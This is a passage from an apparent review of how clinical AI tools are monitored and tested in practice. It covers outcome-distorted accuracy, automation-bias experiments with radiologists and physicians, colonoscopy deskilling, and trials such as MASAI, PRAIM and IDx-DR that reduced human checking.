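A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 inpatients would deteriorate if nobody intervened. A tool flags 200 patients, including 90 of those 100, and clinicians treat everyone it flags.

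| Deteriorations among flagged patients that treatment prevents | None | Half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 55 | 40 |
| Flags that appear right | 45% | 23% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 82% | 75% |

The tool is equally good at finding patients at risk in all three columns, but it looks worse the more patients the treatment saves. If treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, apparent sensitivity falls by almost as much as in the monitoring example above, so a successful launch could set off the alarm. If tired nurses instead began to ignore half the alerts, about 78 patients would deteriorate rather than 55, but the share of flags that appear right would rise from 23% to 34%, and the hospital might think the tool had improved.

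Retraining on these records can turn an apparent fault into a real one. The flagged patients had an average risk of 45% without treatment, but only 23% of them deteriorated in the records. If the hospital flags patients with a risk above 30%, a model retrained on the records may stop flagging many of the patients it flagged before. They would then go untreated and deteriorate more often, and the next round of retraining would restore the alerts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) calls this danger "updating away useful signals" and says that hospitals need new methods to distinguish it from genuine distribution shift.

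The problem mainly affects tools that predict future events. Treating a woman after a mammogram does not change whether she had cancer when it was taken, so confirmed diagnoses remain a fair test of a tool that reads the images.

For predictive tools, one remedy is to withhold the output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians depend on the tool, because patients whose alerts are withheld may receive worse care. In the example, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 1,400 patients to observe 69 who would deteriorate without treatment. The tool would have flagged 62 of them, and if treatment prevents half of such deteriorations, about 31 patients would suffer avoidable harm in a single test.

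The paper therefore turns to causal inference, which uses existing records to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. The hospital doesn't have to withhold alerts, but it needs to know which patients received treatment and what else influenced the decision. If doctors treated some patients because they looked unwell, and nobody recorded this, the hospital could still confuse the effect of the treatment with a failure of the model.

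## Experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong output

A common objection to demanding robustness is that a fragile tool does little harm as long as a clinician checks its output, because the nurse who examines the patient will notice a wrong sepsis alert and the radiologist will see a cancer that the program missed. The objection depends on a high q, the chance in the earlier decision rule that a check catches a wrong output. The worked examples set q at 80% for illustration, but investigators can estimate it by giving clinicians output known to be wrong and counting how often they still reach the right answer.

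Clinicians' accuracy without AI sets a rough upper limit on q, because someone who would misread a scan unaided is unlikely to notice when a program misreads it the same way. Automation bias lowers q further by leading clinicians away from answers they would have reached alone.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the investigators had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

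| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was.

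Taken at face value, these results put q between 0.20 and 0.46. But a wrong category does not always lead to the wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which early-stage radiology residents who received correct guidance chose the right category in only 44% of malignant cases but the right management in 92%. Dratsch and colleagues also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so the gap of up to 60 points includes the benefit of correct suggestions.

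The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. It is unclear whether such a high error rate raises or lowers the estimate. Radiologists may become more careful after noticing several mistakes, in which case q would be lower in a clinic where mistakes are rare.

The experiment resembles a distribution shift because the first 10 suggestions were correct. Radiologists are in a similar position when their hospital's program has worked well for a year and a new scanner then arrives. But every radiologist in the experiment saw those 10 suggestions, so the results do not show how much the correct suggestions contributed to the bias.

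In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

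The simulation with residents showed a similar pattern. Misleading output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well as before. Experience therefore seems to protect against automation bias, but it is unclear how completely. The aneurysm study had only 30 readings at each level of experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on the most experienced readers. A hospital that relies on clinicians to check the output still needs to consider how experienced its overnight staff are.

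### Wrong all-clears

A wrong all-clear may lead a clinician to stop looking, whereas a false alarm at least points to something they can examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of them gave the suspicious area too little attention, rather than weighing it against the AI's suggestion and then deferring to the AI.

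Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe, without regard to how often the system misses cases. They expect the problem to worsen as trust in a system grows. They also expect hospitals to overlook it, because the record of a missed diagnosis would show a clinician's oversight and no wrong recommendation from the AI. The paper is conceptual, so these are hypotheses.

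They also argue that requiring clinicians to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's output cannot help here, because without an alert there is no moment at which to require it. That is true of a ward alarm, which may be silent for days. It is less convincing for image reading, where a hospital could require radiologists to record an opinion on every image before seeing the program's result. But they would then have to read every image in full, so the program would save them no time.

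### Biased models, with and without explanations

Ferrario and Loi left open whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

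Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the team had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps (the saliency maps described earlier). For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density.

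| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The table gives changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The biased models lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. If a tool performed like the standard model for most patients and like a biased one for the rest, clinicians who saw no explanations would do worse on average with the tool than without it once the second group exceeded about 20% of patients. A change in a hospital's patients could push that group past 20% even if the model stayed the same. For example, a model that mistakes old age for pneumonia becomes more harmful as the share of older patients grows.

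Explanations reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is still compatible with a useful benefit, though not with one large enough to undo the whole loss. As Jabbour describes the problem, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. For example, a heat map highlighting the ribs helps only if the clinician realises that a pneumonia model should not rely on bone.

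Explanations can increase clinicians' stated trust without improving their decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave high ratings for trust and understandability to explanations made with Grad-CAM, a common way of producing heat maps. The survey does not show whether these clinicians would have noticed an error.

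The same review describes an experiment that did measure decisions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heat maps added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, reported the most understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they were not medical experts, and being satisfied with an explanation does not mean using it to reject a wrong diagnosis. If an explanation makes clinicians trust right and wrong output equally, it may lower q.

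### Physicians advised by language models

Language models add a difficulty because they can present a wrong diagnosis in fluent, plausible text. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of how physicians respond to such errors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

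The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the unaltered recommendations, which the investigators treated as error-free. For the other half, the investigators inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a single error, because the second group received correct advice in three of its six cases. If the errors affected only the other three cases, and all six were equally hard, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about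 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

That would put q at around 0.6, higher than in the mammography experiment but below the assumed 0.8. It may still be too high for physicians who read the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers probably came from physicians who never saw the error. Because every physician had access to advice, the trial does not show whether those given partly wrong advice would have done better without any.

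*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) suggests that the physicians who gain most from advice may also be the most exposed to its errors. In the study, lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the models gave biased responses, and asking the models to reason further did not solve the problem.

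Physicians can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Physicians therefore need to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, and making them more suspicious of every recommendation would be a poor way to achieve this.

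### Attempts to make checking follow reliability

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that systems could show the probability of each output, that users could learn how a system reasons, and that clinicians should feel accountable for their own decisions. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related idea with 72 physicians who had AI training. They assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied these ratings.

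Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that a display can improve decisions and not only attitudes. The overall score does not show whether the physicians rejected more wrong recommendations or accepted more right ones. The trial also did not test the general accuracy figure separately from the case-by-case ratings, and only the ratings could help a physician identify which recommendations to doubt.

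The deliberate errors may also have made the ratings look more useful than they would be in practice. Three independent models have a good chance of disagreeing with a mistake an investigator inserted, but they may be less likely to disagree with one ChatGPT makes on its own, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The traffic light would then be green for a wrong answer. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors would be a harder test.

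None of the experiments above warned clinicians when a case was unlike the training data, which the detectors described earlier could do. The value of such a warning depends partly on what clinicians do when it does not appear. Suppose they normally catch 40 of every 100 errors, and a detector puts a warning on 50 of the 100. If they catch 80% of the errors with a warning and still catch 40% of the others, they catch 60. But if the lack of a warning reassures them so much that they catch none of the others, they catch 40, the same as without the detector. An experiment on warnings would therefore need to report separately how many errors clinicians catch among cases with a warning and among those without one.

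The evidence on training is mostly indirect. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all received 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice, so training of that kind is not sufficient protection. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped at all.

Requiring clinicians to record a judgement before they see the output addresses the bias more directly, since the program cannot influence a judgement already recorded. Karraz and Shahin cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues showing that this kind of requirement reduces overreliance. Buçinca's participants were members of the public answering questions about meals, so the result may not carry over to clinicians. A radiologist who has committed to an opinion might also be slow to change it when the program is right.

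### Detection after the AI is switched off

The experiments so far concern mistakes made while AI is giving advice. Long use might also weaken the skills clinicians need to check that advice, an effect called deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to mark possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. As part of a randomized trial, the program was active on only some dates, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in roughly the three months after.

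The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. The rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

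Although the trial varied the use of AI by date, the comparison before and after AI was introduced was observational, so other changes could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could be responsible. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, possibly in part because those centres had an unusually good first period.

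Colonoscopies with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. Deskilling could explain this if AI made up for only part of the lost skill. But the figures would be the same if busier clinics or different patients had lowered detection by 6 points for everyone and AI had raised it by 3. A comparison group of endoscopists who worked during the same months without ever using AI could help distinguish these explanations.

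The consequences for patients are also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study by Budzyń and colleagues in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool reliably does it, and focus on other tasks. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied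 to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

Later evidence is mixed. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists at one Japanese centre through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that endoscopists who already had high detection rates continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither an improvement nor a loss of skill.

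*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers per colonoscopy without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. However, the study did not randomize patients. Its groups were well matched on the recorded characteristics, but the result could still be due to cancer being more common in the group examined without AI.

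If deskilling is real, q will fall over time even among clinicians who were good at checking when the hospital introduced the tool. The current evidence is too weak to estimate the size of that fall, but strong enough to justify the separate audits that van de Sande and colleagues propose.

### A weaker check and the decision rule

In the earlier example, where the burden of a check was 2.4 units and the harm from each missed error was 100 units, clinicians could stop checking a tool that was wrong less than 3% of the time. If automation bias halves q from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 2.4 / (0.4 × 100), or 6%. Clinicians could then stop checking a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, though its error rate hasn't changed.

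The table shows what happens with 1,000 outputs from this tool, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Errors that reach patients | Harm from errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks catch 80% of errors | 10 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| Checks catch 40% of errors | 30 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| No checks | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The tool passes because skipping the check has a lower total cost than checking badly. But patients are worse off without a check than with either kind, and the total cost is well above the 3,400 for effective checking. The threshold is higher because the check has lost value, not because the tool has become safer.

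The hospital would do better to restore the check if it can. At a 5% error rate, a check that catches 80% of errors prevents 4 units of harm per output on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. Requiring radiologists to record their opinions first would therefore be worthwhile even if it raised the cost of a check from 2.4 units to 3.5. If the hospital cannot restore the check, it should reconsider whether to use the tool at all.

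A low catch rate (q) does the most harm after a shift that makes the tool wrong more often. Suppose a new scanner raises the tool's error rate to 20%, so that 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Clinicians who catch 80% of the errors miss 40, while those who catch 40% miss 120. If clinicians have learned to look less closely after years of good performance, q will be low when errors become more common.

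## Trials in which AI reduced or replaced human checking

Experiments with prepared cases can show how often clinicians catch a wrong output, but no patient's care depends on the answers. To learn what happens to patients when people check less, investigators have to remove some checking from real care and follow the patients. The clearest example is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial in the Swedish breast screening programme.

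### One reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a trial that compared screening with AI to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two groups. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the ordinary group 52,872 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

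In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. A radiologist read each mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

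### Cancers that appear between screenings

A higher detection rate does not show that it was safe to drop the second reader. The program might have helped radiologists find more cancers among the mammograms with a score of 10, while a lone reader missed dangerous cancers among the other mammograms. Screening results would not reveal those misses, because women who aren't recalled have no further tests.

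Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The count includes them whatever score the AI program gave, so they reveal cancers that it missed. In MASAI, their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

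Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, so the figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those is overdiagnosis, even though it raises sensitivity.

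The European panel thinks the additional cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a cancer that would never have caused symptoms could look the same when detected. Cancer rates at later screening rounds would help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

Many interval cancers would also occur no matter how many people read the mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight. The total number of interval cancers therefore measures the women's outcomes well but the readers' performance only roughly.

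### What a non-inferiority margin allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether screening with AI was unacceptably worse than ordinary screening, not whether it was better. In such a trial, the investigators decide in advance the largest worsening they will accept, called the margin. They may call the new method non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for the comparison lies within the margin.

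The margin in MASAI was 20%, so the entire confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The table compares this result with three invented ones.

| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a margin of 1.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | Non-inferior, and possibly better or somewhat worse |
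| 0.70 to 0.95 | Better |
| 0.74 to 1.34 | Inconclusive |
| 1.02 to 1.15 | Worse, yet still non-inferior |

MASAI passed narrowly. If a and b are the numbers of interval cancers in the two groups, an approximate interval for the ratio comes from

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

If the same 175 interval cancers had been split evenly between the groups, the confidence interval would have been the one in the third row, and the trial would have been inconclusive. Investigators need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.2)², or 472, interval cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority when the two methods are equally good. At the Swedish rate, that requires roughly 270,000 women per group, five times as many as MASAI had.

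The upper limit of 1.18 corresponds to 0.32 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. Screening 1,000 women with AI saved about 880 readings, so even in this unfavourable case radiologists would have to do about 2,800 more readings to prevent one interval cancer. The earlier decision rule requires this comparison, and the trial makes it possible without measuring the error rate and the catch rate separately. However, the trial shows only the net effect of removing one reader and giving the other help from AI.

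The margin is also more permissive than it looks. If only 31% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight, as in the Swiss data, and the others occur regardless, readers would have to miss 64% more visible cancers for the total number of interval cancers to rise by 20%. Accepting that possibility in return for fewer readings is a value judgement, and women invited for screening might choose a different margin than the investigators did.

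### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose

The German PRAIM study covered more varied conditions than MASAI but was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The sites used mammography machines from five manufacturers, and 119 radiologists took part. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the AI system.

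Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The program tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, and a "safety net" covered the 1.5% that it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the program displayed a warning that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Radiologists therefore formed an opinion before they saw the warning, a proposed remedy for automation bias. In the AI group, they found 204 cancers after accepting such a warning.

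After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. More than half of the difference was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the program's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations in that viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group contained a larger share of healthy women. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to examinations that had a similar chance of landing in either group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Several other adjustments gave similar results,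 but a randomized trial would not have needed any of them.

PRAIM also gives some idea of how much checking fell. Radiologists who used the viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The study did not measure reading times in the control group, and normal mammograms may be quicker to read even without AI.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The calculation's weakness is that it counts only cancers that a radiologist found. Radiologists found 45 among the tagged examinations, or one in about 5,800. Any cancers missed by both the radiologists and the program would appear later as interval cancers, which the team planned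 to track for two to three years.

The detection rate among tagged examinations also differed between the groups, at one cancer per 7,700 examinations in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group. Automation bias could explain this if the tag led radiologists to look less carefully. But a radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged examination might also have switched to the usual software before filing the report, which would have put the cancer in the control group. With only 45 cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

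### An eye test that no clinician reads

IDx-DR replaces more human checking than either mammography program, because no clinician reads the images. Staff in a primary care practice photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the program determines whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the program on 900 patients at ten American practices. A pivotal trial is the main study a manufacturer submits to a regulator, here the US Food and Drug Administration.

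The study had no comparison group and did not follow patients to see who lost vision. Every patient had the AI test and a fuller set of images, which expert photographers took and a specialist centre graded. Against the centre's grades, the program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset.

The program gave 581 patients an all-clear, and 25 of those results (4.3%) were wrong. That is above the 3% threshold in the earlier illustrations, but those illustrations assumed that every error did the same harm. IDx-DR flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, so its misses were mostly milder cases, for which a delay until the next examination does less damage. The harm also depends on what would happen without the program. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of patients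 with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so many of the rest would have no specialist's check for the program to replace.

The trial ran under narrow conditions. All the practices used the same model of camera for the AI test. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of standardized training. A second algorithm checked the quality of each set of images within seconds. If the quality was too low, the operator could try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try up to three times more. About a quarter of patients needed the drops. Patients with known severe retinopathy, earlier retinal surgery or persistent vision loss could not take part. Under these conditions, the program gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the specialist centre had graded.

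Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the program under looser conditions at a German diabetes hospital. They gave no eye drops, did not let staff retake rejected images, and used a second model of camera for some patients. The program gave no result for 36.6% of the 875 patients, and for 68% of those with pupils under 3 mm wide. With practice, a medical student's share of rejected image sets fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it was 19% after a break of more than six months.

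When the program did give a grade, it rated the disease as less severe than an ophthalmologist had in 4.8% of cases and as more severe in 41.0%. These error rates are not directly comparable with those in the American study, because the hospital's patients were different and one ophthalmologist's examination is a weaker standard than grading by a specialist centre. The increase in missing results is easier to interpret. As in the Thai clinics, the quality check rejected poor images, here taken through small pupils, which the model still could not read. This left more than a third of patients in need of another examination.

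All three studies relied on limits of this kind.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | IDx-DR pivotal trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomized trial | Observational comparison | Accuracy test without a comparison group |
| Human reading that remained | One or two radiologists | Two radiologists | None |
| Software | One version | AI models updated three times | Locked before the study |
| Some of the limits on use | Two readers for the highest scores | Thresholds set on German data, trained users, live monitoring by the manufacturer | One camera model, trained operators, quality check, excluded patients |
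| Main outcome | Interval cancers | Cancers found at screening and recalls | Agreement with expert grading |

A clinic that wants to rely on one of these results needs to apply the trial's limits as well as use its software. That can be easier than making a model robust, because buying the right camera is simpler than building a program that works with every camera.

### Sepsis alerts and deaths

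Few researchers have measured whether hospital sepsis alerts help patients. Of the 11 studies in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three examined treatment or patients' outcomes rather than accuracy alone.

One study of TREWS, an alert system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1).

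*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but the study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded. It compared quick responses with slow or absent ones, rather than comparing hospitals with and without the system.

An invented example shows how such a difference can arise even if alerts do nothing. Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on well-staffed shifts, where 14% die and clinicians confirm 80% of alerts in time. Another 1,000 arrive on understaffed shifts, where 20% die and clinicians confirm 40% in time. Mortality is then 16.0% among patients with a timely confirmation and 18.5% among the others, a 2.5-point gap due entirely to staffing. Adjustment can remove the gap only if the records show how well staffed each shift was.

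A trial at one hospital in Thailand randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to ordinary care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. The alert led staff to treat more patients promptly, but these figures do not measure its effect on survival. A simple rule based on temperature, heart rate and breathing might have worked as well, and testing that would require a trial with the rule as a third option.

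An alert's effect also depends on whether staff keep responding to it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Even if quick responses caused the whole 3.3-point difference in the TREWS study, a hospital that responded quickly to 13% of its septic patients' alerts would save about four lives per 1,000 such patients, rather than 33.

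### Trials as grounds for trust

People who think trust in medical AI should rest on randomized trials often compare it with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. On this view, clinicians can also rely on an opaque program if patients do better, or no worse, when clinicians use it.

Trials also improve on accuracy tests by including the clinicians. If radiologists follow wrong suggestions, nurses ignore alerts or patients fail to attend a referral, the outcomes reflect it. Accuracy tests can also be misleading about accuracy itself. For example, a study of stored data found that a program diagnosed childhood cataracts better than doctors, but a later randomized trial found it less accurate than senior consultants.

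Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, recount that case and accept that randomized trials are the best method available. But they argue that randomizing patients is not enough when the treatment works through clinicians. Randomization makes the two groups of patients alike on average, but bias can still enter afterwards.

Differences between clinicians are one source of bias. Genin and Grote examined seven early trials, most of them about endoscopy, and found that those reporting the number of clinicians had enrolled only four to eight each. Often it was unclear who had treated which patients. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and assigns three of them at random to work with AI. The seniors can't be split evenly between the groups, and there is a one in ten chance that they all end up in the same one. Any difference in outcomes could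 then be due to seniority.

A large number of patients does not make up for this. If each clinician works in only one group, a standard formula divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients who share a clinician. With 1,000 patients, six clinicians and a correlation of 0.05, the trial carries about as much information as one with 108 unrelated patients. Having each clinician treat some patients with AI and some without would reduce the problem, though habits learned with the AI might carry over to the other patients.

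The effect of the AI can also depend on the clinician's experience. Genin and Grote cite an experiment by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which less experienced dermatologists benefited considerably from a program's advice on skin cancer. Experienced dermatologists benefited only slightly, and did worse with the advice in cases where they had been confident of their own diagnosis. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore overstate how much the program would help a department of senior doctors.

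Another source of bias is that clinicians know they are in a trial. Those without AI may try to beat it, which Genin and Grote call the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. In one endoscopy trial, investigators gave the control group a sham AI so that doctors would not know which group they were in. This removes the rivalry, but doctors who know someone is watching may still work more carefully than usual.

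That last problem affects how much checking a clinic can give up. Readers in MASAI and PRAIM were new to the AI programs they used. Eisemann and colleagues warn that radiologists' behaviour might change as they get used to the technology. If a lone reader grows less attentive after five years of low scores that nearly always prove right, interval cancers could increase even if the software and the patients stay the same.

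These limitations are a reason to count clinicians as well as patients when judging the size of a trial, and to keep measuring outcomes after the trial ends. They don't make stored-data studies preferable, because those studies include no clinicians at work.

### Another country, scanner or software version

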